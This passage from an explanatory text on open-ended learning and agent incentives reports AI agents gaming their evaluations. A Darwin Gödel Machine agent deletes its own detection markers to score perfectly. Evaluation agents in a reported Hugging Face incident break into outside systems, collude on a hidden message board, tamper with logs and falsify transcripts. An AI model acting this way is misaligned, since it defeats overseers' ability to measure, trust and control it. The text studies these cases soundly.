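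At each time step, every hider received a reward of +1 if no seeker could see any of the hiders, and −1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite. Any agent that strayed too far outside the play area got −10. A game lasted 240 steps, and in the first 96 the seekers could not move and nobody received any reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The agents received nothing for touching a box or a ramp, yet they went through six strategies:

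| New strategy | Team | Games played by then (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Start of training |
| Building shelters from boxes and locking them | Hiders | 25 million |
| Using ramps to climb into the shelters | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena | Hiders | 110 million |
| Riding on top of boxes to reach the shelters | Seekers | 380 million |
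| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | Later |

The reward formula stayed the same throughout, but the behaviour that earned reward changed whenever the other team learned something. Suppose a hider stays in a closed shelter for all 144 scoring steps. It earns 144 against seekers that cannot use ramps. If the seekers learn to climb in after 44 steps and keep the hider in view, it earns 44 − 100 = −56. If the hiders lock the ramps first, it earns 144 again. So even though no one wrote a rule about ramps, the hiders now have an incentive to lock them.

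In effect, one team's explicit incentives consist of the formula and the other team's current behaviour. Baker and colleagues could write only the formula. It stays fixed during the run, but its ranking of behaviours changes with the opponents, just as the ranking in novelty search changes with the archive.

Box surfing, Baker and colleagues' term for riding on boxes, relied on an unintended property of the simulated physics. An agent could apply a force to itself whether or not it stood on the ground, so if it stood on a box and grabbed it, the force moved both. Seekers brought a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed from the ramp onto the box, and rode it to the shelter.

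Surfing was possible from the first game but became common only after about 380 million games. Baker and colleagues had expected the locking of ramps to be the final stage. Had they stopped training at 200 million games, they could easily have concluded that the physics was sound enough for their purposes. Surfing probably took so long to appear because it offers little advantage while seekers can push a ramp up to the shelter. Seekers had little incentive to find it until the hiders took the ramps away. A flaw can therefore go unused for a long time until a change elsewhere in the system makes it important.

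Whether surfing counts as a hack depends on what Baker and colleagues wanted. It was a success as evidence that competition keeps producing new strategies, and they count it as one of their six stages. But they also hoped for skills that matter in the physical world, and their discussion lists surfing among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should rule out. The same list includes hiders that left the arena while shielding themselves with boxes.

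Baker and colleagues also tested whether the agents' skills carried over to five related tasks. Training in hide-and-seek helped slightly on three of them. On a task that required building a shelter around an object, agents that had built shelters in the game learned a little more slowly than agents with no prior training. The reward for winning had led them to build shelters in the game without giving them a general ability to do so. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse.

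Little of this was visible in the rewards. One team's gain is the other's loss, so a constant average may mean that both teams are improving or that neither is. Baker and colleagues therefore also tracked how far the objects moved and how many the agents locked. They acknowledge that the game is bounded and probably ends with the sixth strategy, so it is open-ended only up to that point.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

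More recent systems apply the same principles to software agents that rewrite themselves. A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible to find, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system begins with a single coding agent, which consists of a foundation model and some code that lets it run commands and edit files. The model itself never changes. Only the code around it does, in a loop of four steps:

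1. The program picks a parent from the archive. It gives an agent with benchmark score α and n working children the weight w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n), and chooses at random in proportion to these weights.
2. The parent modifies itself. A separate model reads the parent's logs from a task it failed and proposes one general improvement, and the parent writes that feature into its own code. The result is a child.
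3. The program evaluates the child on ten benchmark tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents attempt 200 in total.
4. The program adds the child to the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. It discards all others.

The weights favour agents that score well and have few children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children has a weight of 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become a parent. Any agent with less than a perfect score can be chosen at any time.

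Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench tasks require agents to fix problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. After 80 iterations, with models released in 2024 and early 2025, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks it attempted, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent reached 30.7%, up from 14.2%. The agents' new features included more precise editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and selects the best.

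The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the smaller set of Polyglot tasks that guided the search. The gain was 24 points on those tasks and 16.5 on the full benchmark, so nearly a third of the apparent improvement did not carry over. Such a gap can arise without cheating, because choosing the best of many agents by their results on 50 tasks selects partly for luck and for skills specific to those tasks.

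However, much of the improvement was real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its development, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The agent from the Polyglot run showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

Zhang and colleagues tested what the main components contributed by running two ablations, versions of the system with one part removed. In the first, the original agent made all the modifications, so the agents could get better at solving tasks but not at improving agents. In the second, the program kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive. They also tried a greedy version that always chose the best agent as the parent.

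| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (smaller set) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes all modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, the Polyglot score did not improve. A single bad modification could damage every later version, whereas the complete system could return to an older agent. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. These comparisons rest on few runs because one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. However, three runs on Polyglot gave similar results, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

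As safeguards, Zhang and colleagues ran all agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach, and set a time limit on each run. The agents could change their own Python code but not the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The researchers also monitored scores and code changes, and could use the archive to trace every modification to its origin. They report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

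Most of these measures limit the damage an agent can do without making the benchmark better reflect what the designers want. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

### A perfect score without a solution

A further experiment with the same system produced a clear case of reward hacking. When its input became very long, the language model powering the agents sometimes faked tool use. For example, it wrote that it had run a set of tests and all had passed, when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues wanted the system to evolve an agent that did not do this.

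Special markers made it possible to detect fabricated tool calls automatically. An agent's code wrote them into the record whenever the agent really used a tool, so if they appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it earned one point if the record contained no fabrications and, only then, could earn a second for using tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks.

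The search ran for 150 iterations. Agent 96 scored 1.67 and had made real progress. Its lineage had improved the records of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting fabricated passages from the text. Agent 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. Without the markers, the detector could find nothing, but the model could still fabricate tool use. The exploit disabled the measurement, as did the GenProg candidate that deleted the target files.

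Zhang and colleagues report observing the hack and reproduce the code change that caused it, but they do not explain what prompted them to look. They could not have found the problem from the score, which ranked the hacked agent above the one that had made real progress. The hack was visible in the code change, which the archive had preserved.

The model's purpose in making the change is less clear. A comment in the new code describes it as a switch from text markers to a structured format. That description could be a cover story, or the change could have been an ordinary attempt to tidy up. The search would reward the result either way, so the hack is evidence of a specification gap but not necessarily of an intent to cheat.

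Zhang and colleagues hid the detection functions from the agents during self-modification because hacking was more frequent when the agents could see them, but this did not prevent the hack. In the main experiment, the model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's private tests, so it could have suggested building in the answers. It seems not to have used this obvious loophole, as Zhang and colleagues found no sign of it when they inspected the logs and modifications by hand.

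If each agent had a one in 10,000 chance of hacking the score, a run of 150 independent agents would have only a 1.5% chance of containing a hack. The true rate in this setting was therefore probably much higher, though one run is too few to estimate it. Zhang and colleagues see the case as evidence that optimising a number often leads to bad outcomes. This problem is one reason other researchers guide open-ended search with models of what humans find interesting.

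### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the step that decides what to improve. People had written that step for coding, and it worked because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing its own code. Getting better at writing poetry doesn't improve an agent's ability to edit its code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Hyperagents*, 2026) therefore combined the part that solves tasks and the part that modifies agents into a single program that can rewrite all of its own code.

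| Component | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Code that solves the tasks | Editable | Editable |
| Step that decides what to improve | Fixed | Editable |
| Rule for choosing parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Evaluation | Fixed | Fixed |

The new system did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine on coding, but better in other fields. On a task that involved predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, its median score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.71, while the original system stayed at 0. The starting score exaggerates the improvement, because the first agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. A version of the original system that people had adapted to the task by hand reached 0.59, which was not statistically significantly different from 0.71.

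The agents also became better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them develop graders for mathematical proofs, a task they had never seen. The median score rose from 0 to 0.63 within 50 iterations. Transferring only the part that modifies agents produced a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for transferring only the part that solves tasks.

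The improvements included a memory that the agents had written for themselves to store conclusions for later versions. In one entry, they described the most accurate paper reviewer so far, at 63%, as too harsh because it accepted only 25% of the papers, and recommended combining it with a more balanced version that had scored 61%. This entry recorded a weakness that the accuracy score did not show, although agents can also learn reward hacking from stored memories.

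In the robotics task, the agents wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The final test was to raise the robot's body as high as possible. Rewarding height directly gave a score of 0.348. The evolved agents' reward functions reached a median of 0.372, usually because they got the robot to jump instead of standing tall. This is another case of deception, because rewarding the goal directly worked less well than using a different reward. The task also adds a second specification, since the designer specifies how to score the agent and the agent specifies how to reward the robot. Either one may miss what the designer wanted.

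The safeguards resembled the earlier ones, with sandboxes, limits on computing resources, human oversight and complete logs. The agents also had no access to the final test tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that this keeps the answers from leaking but does not stop agents from gaming the training score.

They kept evaluation fixed, and in the main experiments parent selection too, partly for safety. They describe this as a limit on self-improvement that future work might remove. Preliminary results suggest that agents could learn to improve the rule for choosing parents. If agents could also edit the evaluation, they would no longer need to find a flaw in it. They could make it reward whatever they already produced, as the nectar eaters did in the hypothetical world where agents rewrote the selection rule.

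Other successors change different parts of the loop. Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent and its descendants (its clade) are. If some descendants have hacked their scores, this measure could also favour ancestors that did not hack theirs, and so direct more of the search towards the hack. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, which leaves less opportunity to test a modification before the agent uses it.

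### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, published an investigation in August. According to the opening of the report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They focused on the period from 7 to 13 July.

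OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack, according to the summary in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*.

The agents seem to have been trying to get a better score. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood contractor, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

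OpenAI initially reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on a company blog, METR reached the somewhat different conclusion that the agents' apparent motive was to understand how the scorer worked. Unlike stolen solutions, that knowledge could have earned them credit without right answers. The same summary reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were falsified, which makes the agents' records a less reliable guide to their motives.

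This is only a partial case of open-endedness. The agents had a fixed task with a fixed score, and no rule rewarded them for novelty. Evaluations normally measure agents without creating new ones from those that succeed, so there was no selection between generations, unlike in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A week of activity also cannot show that the agents would have kept producing things that were both new and learnable.

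The message board nevertheless served partly as an archive, because it let agents build on what others had found. At the invented rate of one in 10,000, the probability that at least one of 1,200 independent agents finds a given loophole is about 11%. A discovery usually affects only the agent that made it if the agents are isolated, but all 1,200 can use it if they share a message board. Isolation was therefore a safeguard for the evaluation's scores as well as for outside systems.

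METR wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones and how training and deployment produced them. A flaw in the scorer can explain why cheating would have worked, but not why the agents tried so hard. If the agents were not being trained on the evaluation, a high score would have brought them no reward, so their interest in it most likely came from earlier training.

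## How do learning agents acquire incentives of their own?

There are several ways agents can acquire incentives of their own, such as the OpenAI agents' apparent interest in high scores. Evolution can give agents an inborn reward that they learn from throughout their lives. A selection process that runs on top of ordinary learning can favour behaviour that the learners' own reward discourages. An agent can also learn a goal that fits its training tasks but differs from the one its designer intended.

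### Inborn evaluations

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn if natural selection were the only feedback. The agents in their simulated world received no external reward, but each inherited two small neural networks. The action network turned what the agent sensed into a move, and the evaluation network turned the same input into a score for the agent's situation.

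Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this world as a grid of 100 by 100 cells with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Their agents learn in four steps:

1. The agent senses the nearest objects in each of four directions, along with its own health and energy.
2. The action network chooses a direction, and the agent moves.
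3. The evaluation network scores the new situation, and the agent subtracts the score of the previous one: r = E(now) − E(before).
4. If r is positive, the agent becomes more likely to make the same move in the same situation. If r is negative, it becomes less likely to.

Suppose an agent's evaluation network gives open ground a score of 0.4 and a cell beside a plant a score of 0.6. Moving next to a plant produces r = 0.2, so the agent learns to approach plants. A mutant whose network gives 0.6 to cells beside a carnivore would learn to approach carnivores in the same way. The evaluation network never changes during an agent's life. Only selection can correct it, because agents with bad evaluations tend to die before they reproduce.

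Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together produced populations that survived to the end of the simulation more often than either did alone. They then ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out. They linked the extinction to an effect they called shielding, in which a well-adapted part of an agent protects a badly adapted part from selection. For example, if agents are born with good reflexes, a bad evaluation may do little harm at first. Selection then hardly acts on the evaluation, and harmful mutations can accumulate in it.

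The original study reported no statistical tests and left out details such as the learning rates. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo therefore ran 4,000 trials of each version, each lasting up to 2,000 steps, and measured how long it took for all the agents in a trial to die.

| Version with neural networks | Mean survival (steps) | Trials with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
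| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Neither (fixed random weights) | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

Among the neural-network agents, those that both learned and evolved again survived longest, but evolution contributed less than learning. Agents that only learned survived 109 steps longer than agents with fixed weights, and adding evolution extended survival by another 61. Without learning, evolution shortened survival by 69 steps. The trials may have been too short for selection to have much effect, since an agent with full energy can make 333 moves before it starves. Agents that used a short list of adjustable rules instead of neural networks lived even longer. With learning alone, they survived 74 steps longer than the neural agents that both learned and evolved, so the choice between rules and neural networks mattered more here than evolution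 did.

### When learning works against selection

An internal reward can also make learning counteract evolution. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) studied evolving agents that also learned during their lives from a reward based on energy. The agents had to choose to mate to have offspring, but mating did not earn them this reward, so they learned to lose interest in mating. Adding a reward for mating solved the problem.

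Here the researchers wrote the internal reward themselves. Rewarding energy seems reasonable because an agent needs it to survive and reproduce, but an agent that saves its energy and never mates has no descendants. A designer who gives agents a reward and selects them by a separate rule has to make sure the reward and the rule are compatible.

Agents might avoid some of these problems if their rewards could change during their lives. Bailey (2024) used a simple simulated ecosystem to test an algorithm that updates rewards through learning and expectation. When the environment changed in ways that threatened the agents' survival, the population abandoned a harmful behaviour that had earned reward at first. The agents in Ackley and Littman's world could not have done this within one lifetime. But if rewards keep changing, a designer who inspects them once learns only what the agents valued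 at that moment.

### The optimal reward problem

These cases suggest that an internal reward should match the selection rule as closely as possible. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that a reward that differs from the selection rule can produce better results under that same rule. They considered a designer, or evolution, choosing the internal reward for an agent that will spend its life learning. The optimal reward is

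r* = argmax_{r ∈ R} E[F(h)].

R is the set of rewards to choose from. The history h is everything that happens when the agent learns from reward r in a randomly chosen environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. E is the expected value over environments and chance events. The agent learns only from r and never receives F. The best r is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness.

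Singh and colleagues tested this on agents in a 6-by-6 grid, divided by barriers into four rooms. One corner had food and another had water. Their positions varied between environments but stayed the same throughout an agent's life. Eating relieved an agent's hunger for one step and added one point to its fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, the agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

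The agents learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates how much future reward will follow from each action in each situation. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The reward that led to the highest fitness had these values:

| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Best internal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
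| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

This reward penalises thirst by 0.04, the difference between the first two rows, although thirst does not directly affect fitness. Every reward that beat the best reward based only on fitness also penalised thirst.

The penalty helps because the agent has to learn within a limited lifetime. If only eating earns reward, a hungry and thirsty agent gets no immediate reward for drinking. The food is at least five moves away, so even an agent that walks straight there has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of arriving before it is thirsty again. Q-learning also passes information about a reward back to earlier steps gradually, so the agent may need many trips to learn that drinking helps. With the penalty, its reward rises from −0.05 to −0.01 as soon as it drinks.

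If the thirst penalty is too large, however, the agent does better by never leaving the water. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 steps of walking between food and water bring five meals and ten thirsty steps, while 20 steps beside the water bring no meals and two thirsty steps. If each meal is worth 0.5 and the penalty for each thirsty step is p, walking earns 2.5 − 10p and staying earns −2p. With p = 0.04, walking earns 2.1 and staying earns −0.08. With p = 0.5, walking earns −2.5 and staying earns −1. Singh and colleagues also observed that some rewards kept agents free of thirst much more often but stopped them from eating enough.

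Even without the penalty, walking earns 2.5 and staying earns nothing, so an agent that could work out the best behaviour immediately would not need the penalty. The optimal reward depends on the agent's limitations as well as on the environment, so an agent that learns differently may need a different reward.

A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food was inside two boxes, and an agent could eat only if it opened a closed box and ate on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent slightly more reward when a box was half open than in the agent's usual state. Agents with this reward function learned to open boxes during the first half of their lives, when doing so could not increase their fitness, and started eating as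 soon as the food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward function still had to learn how to use the boxes at that point.

A designer who watched only the first half would have thought opening empty boxes was a pointless habit, but removing it would have lowered fitness later. The preference for opening boxes would have been useless if the food had never arrived. Likewise, if thirst stopped interfering with eating, an agent with the thirst penalty might keep wasting time on trips to the water, much as the foraging agents kept eating nectar.

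Singh and colleagues found these rewards by trying every option in a small set. Evolution might not find the best one, so their results show which rewards selection would favour if it found them. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a journal article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes this as a pressure towards rewards that lead to evolutionary success across environments.

### Hidden incentives from an outer loop

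When a second process selects among agents, an agent's behaviour depends on that selection as well as on its internal reward. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that could improve their future results by changing their own inputs. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately either by understanding its users better or by making them more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call the second effect auto-induced distributional shift.

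"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes whether an incentive exists from whether a learner responds to it. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because it has had too little training. The causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues identify which incentives are present, but whether those incentives are revealed depends partly on the learning algorithm.

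Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step. But always defecting earns −0.5 per step, while always cooperating earns 0. The researchers wanted short-sighted agents, so they set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward. Such an agent should learn to defect, and the incentive to cooperate with its future self should stay hidden.

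This almost always happened without a second process. The researchers then added one, population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The outer loop measured performance by the reward at the last step of each interval, so the researchers had not changed the reward.

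Agents trained in this way often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with short intervals. Within one agent's learning, defecting looks better because it earns 0.5 more now. But the outer loop compares agents, and it copies a consistent cooperator, which earns 0, over a consistent defector, which earns −0.5. Cooperation in this game is not necessarily harmless, because it stands for any way of giving up current performance to influence future inputs, such as changing users' interests so that they become easier to predict.

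This happened even when the outer loop acted after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step, so its current reward already reflects its earlier behaviour. Krueger and colleagues also observed the effect without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a short-sighted Q-learning agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Its current and previous actions were usually the same, so it attributed the benefit of its previous cooperation to its current action. Designing an algorithm to be short-sighted therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

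The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the agents between copies of the environment so that another agent faces the consequences of each agent's actions. Suppose a cooperator and a defector swap places at every step. The cooperator always arrives where the defector has just acted and earns −1, while the defector always arrives where the cooperator has just acted and earns 0.5. The outer loop now copies the defector, which behaves short-sightedly, as the designer wanted.

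Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level found without an outer loop. The main exceptions were small populations with short intervals between outer steps. With ten agents and an outer step after every move, cooperation still reached as much as 20%. Context swapping also worked in a second test, in which a deliberately bad prediction of one number made another number easier to predict later.

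It did not work in a simulation of news recommendation, where showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Krueger and colleagues trained groups of 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, which took an outer step every ten time steps. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate more quickly, but it also changed users' interests more and made the user base shift faster. After a few hundred steps, the user base usually consisted of a single type of user. At the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused larger shifts only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and it caused smaller shifts among less accurate ones.

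The failure may have occurred because the recommenders did not have to sacrifice anything. In the game, an agent gave up 0.5 of reward now to improve its next reward, so a swapped cooperator fell behind. In the news simulation, showing users an article they already liked was immediately accurate and also strengthened their interest. Moving the recommender to other users would not make this behaviour less successful.

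The simulation was designed to have recommendations change the users, so it cannot show how large the effect would be on a real platform. It does show that the choice of training method can alter which behaviours a fixed reward encourages. This matters for open-ended systems because many combine learning with an outer selection process, such as POET's transfers between courses.

### Goals that fit the training tasks

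An agent can also acquire an unintended goal when nothing is wrong with its reward and no outer loop interferes. An early description of this problem used a hypothetical agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues studied the problem in reinforcement learning, calling it goal misgeneralisation, and experiments from that period provided concrete examples.

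In one experiment, an agent earned reward for visiting a set of spheres in the correct order. It trained alongside an expert partner that knew the order, so following the partner earned as much reward as working out the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe that reward. It still moved skilfully around obstacles, so it had not become incompetent. It had learned to follow its partner, although its reward had always been for visiting the spheres in the correct order.

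Such experiments showed that a correct reward does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. They used small agents and deliberately chosen training environments, so they did not show how common the problem is. More recently, researchers have studied what language models learn from flawed training environments.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four "vulnerability games", each with a built-in loophole. In one game, the researchers wrote harmful and harmless requests in different styles. The models learned to respond safely to requests in the style associated with testing, but responded unsafely to requests in a style that resembled real use. Ofria's digital organisms had evolved a similar pattern, in which they stopped replicating in the test environment but continued to replicate elsewhere.

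IBM Research also reports that models get better at finding such shortcuts as they become more capable, even while their legitimate performance improves. The researchers put the loopholes into these games on purpose, so the results show what models can learn from flawed training but not how often real training environments have these flaws. The results also do not establish whether the models were pursuing reward or had only learned when a particular response works.

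### Do agents pursue reward?

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* objects to the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. The objection rests on how a reward enters training. The rule-based agents of Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, for example, adjust their policy by

Δθ = α · sign(r) · ∇_θ ln π(a | x).

Here x is what the agent senses, a is the action it took, π(a | x) is the probability of that action, and α is the learning rate. The gradient ∇_θ gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ to make the action more likely. The parameters move in that direction if the reward r is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The reward determines how the policy changes, but it is not an input to the policy's choice of action. The formula does not require the policy to represent reward, let alone seek it.

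On this view, training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action. An agent that earns reward for finding water might acquire a desire for water, a habit of turning left at the barrier, or a tendency to follow other agents. If an agent has never tampered with its reward, training has never strengthened that action, so the agent has no particular reason to start, even if tampering would earn it a huge reward. The agent in the sphere experiment fits this account well, since it kept following its partner even though it could observe that its reward was negative.

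However, this argument does not rule out agents that pursue reward. Q-learning agents such as those of Singh and colleagues normally choose the action with the highest predicted future reward. The prediction may be out of date, but it still estimates reward rather than directly recording which actions training has strengthened.

Training on a wide range of tasks could also make reward a more useful goal. Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 tasks, each scored differently. A habit that works in one task will often fail in the others, but a policy of finding out how the current task is scored and then maximising that score could work in all of them. So could a policy of doing what the task's author intended, as long as the scoring is accurate. If 50 of the tasks have flaws that the agent can exploit, maximising the score would get more reward there than doing what the author intended. The behaviour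 of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident is at least consistent with a policy of maximising the score.

Outer selection provides a third reply, although it also supports Turner's objection. The agents in Krueger and colleagues' game had a policy with a single adjustable number, the probability of defecting. They were far too simple to represent a goal or plan for the next step, but population-based training still led them to sacrifice current reward for future reward. A strong selection process can therefore make agents that do not want anything behave as if they were pursuing a long-term score.

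A designer therefore cannot tell from the training algorithm alone what an agent pursues. The designer has to test the agent in situations where its possible aims would lead to different behaviour, as with the agents that sought either doors or red things.

### Telling a goal from a habit

A habit links a situation to an action, while an agent with a goal chooses actions for their expected results. Psychologists can distinguish the two by changing the value of a result before the animal can learn anything new. In one experiment, rats learned that a lever signalled a repulsively strong dose of salt. When the researchers deprived the rats of salt for the first time, the rats immediately approached the lever and nibbled at it. They could not have learned this from reward because the lever had never brought them anything they liked. Their behaviour depended on what they now needed and what they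 knew about the lever.

Similar tests are possible with artificial agents. Suppose that a researcher trains an agent in the grid with food and water, switches off its learning and then changes the environment. Assume that the agent can see the whole grid and is capable enough to find a new route. Its behaviour after each change can help to distinguish a habit from two possible goals:

| Change after training | Habit of walking to the old place | Goal of relieving thirst | Goal of eating |
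|---|---|---|---|
| The water moves to another corner | Goes to the old corner | Goes to the new corner | Goes to the new corner |
| A barrier blocks the usual route | Keeps trying the usual route | Finds another route | Finds another route |
| Thirst no longer prevents eating | Keeps going to the water | Keeps going to the water | Stays near the food |

The first two changes distinguish a habit from a goal, and the third distinguishes the two goals. Singh and colleagues' agents would behave as if by habit after the first change. They sense their own position, hunger and thirst but not the location of the water, so without further learning they would still go to the old corner. They would do this even though their reward penalises thirst and their learning algorithm maximises predicted reward.

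The same approach can test whether an agent pursues reward itself. The researcher could tell the agent, without retraining it, that the scoring has changed so that the usual solution to a task now scores badly. An agent that is trying to solve the task should still solve it, while one that pursues reward should switch to whatever now scores well. The scores must not also indicate what the designer wants, because an obedient agent might then follow the new scoring as an instruction.

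A single failure does not prove that an agent lacks a goal. It might be trying to reach water but be unable to find a way around the barrier. Similarly, one of Krueger and colleagues' learners might fail to pursue an incentive because it had not trained for long enough. Success is also inconclusive if the agent met similar changes during training, because it could have learned a separate habit for each. The most informative tests use changes that are new to the agent but within its abilities, and check whether many different actions lead to the same result.

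Agents that learn continuously are harder to test. If learning stays on during the test, an agent acting out of habit may adapt within a few attempts after the water is moved, and look as if it had been pursuing water all along. Switching off learning prevents this confusion, but the results then apply only to the agent as it was at that moment.

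## Is it a failure when agents depart from the incentives that shaped them?

An agent-incentive gap usually looks like a fault, as it did when the foraging agents switched to nectar. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that agents can also depart from their explicit incentives in ways a designer might welcome, and they use the human species as their example.

### Humans as a successful departure

Ecoffet and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that the ideal objective of biological evolution was to produce a beneficial general intelligence. Evolution's explicit incentive, survival and reproduction, seems to include nothing about being beneficial or intelligent, yet it led to human intelligence.

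Humans pursue proxies that used to go along with reproduction, such as food, sweetness and sex, rather than reproduction itself. People now use birth control to separate sex from reproduction, and Ecoffet and colleagues note that in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does. So far, this is the same as the case of the nectar eaters.

Unlike the agents in the foraging world, people can examine their own desires. The ability to reason probably spread because it helped people survive, but they can also use it to ask where a craving comes from and whether it deserves to be satisfied, and they have built cultures and institutions around other aims. Ecoffet and colleagues list creativity, virtue, love and justice among these aims, and argue that a society bent on maximising reproduction would eliminate them as inefficient. On this view, nearly everything of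 moral worth comes from humans having gone beyond the incentive that shaped them, so it may be desirable for the agents in an open-ended search to do the same.

The argument that departure can be good covers two kinds of departure. In the first, the environment changes and a proxy stops serving its old function. This requires no thought and happens in many species. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which used to be the sea but is now sometimes the lights of a hotel. In the second, an agent examines its desires and decides against some of them, as when a person on a diet resists a craving that no longer serves its old function. Only the second kind supports the argument.

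Some items on the list are also not clear departures. Parents' love for their children is close to what selection favoured, because children who received care were more likely to survive. Concern for strangers on another continent is a better example of a departure.

### The orthogonality thesis

The opposing argument has four premises:

1. An agent's ability to achieve goals does not determine which goals it has. This is the orthogonality thesis.
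2. An agent that stops pursuing its explicit incentives will pursue something else, and by the first premise its ability does not make that something good.
3. Only a small share of the goals it could end up with are compatible with human welfare.
4. A highly capable agent with any other goal could do enormous harm.

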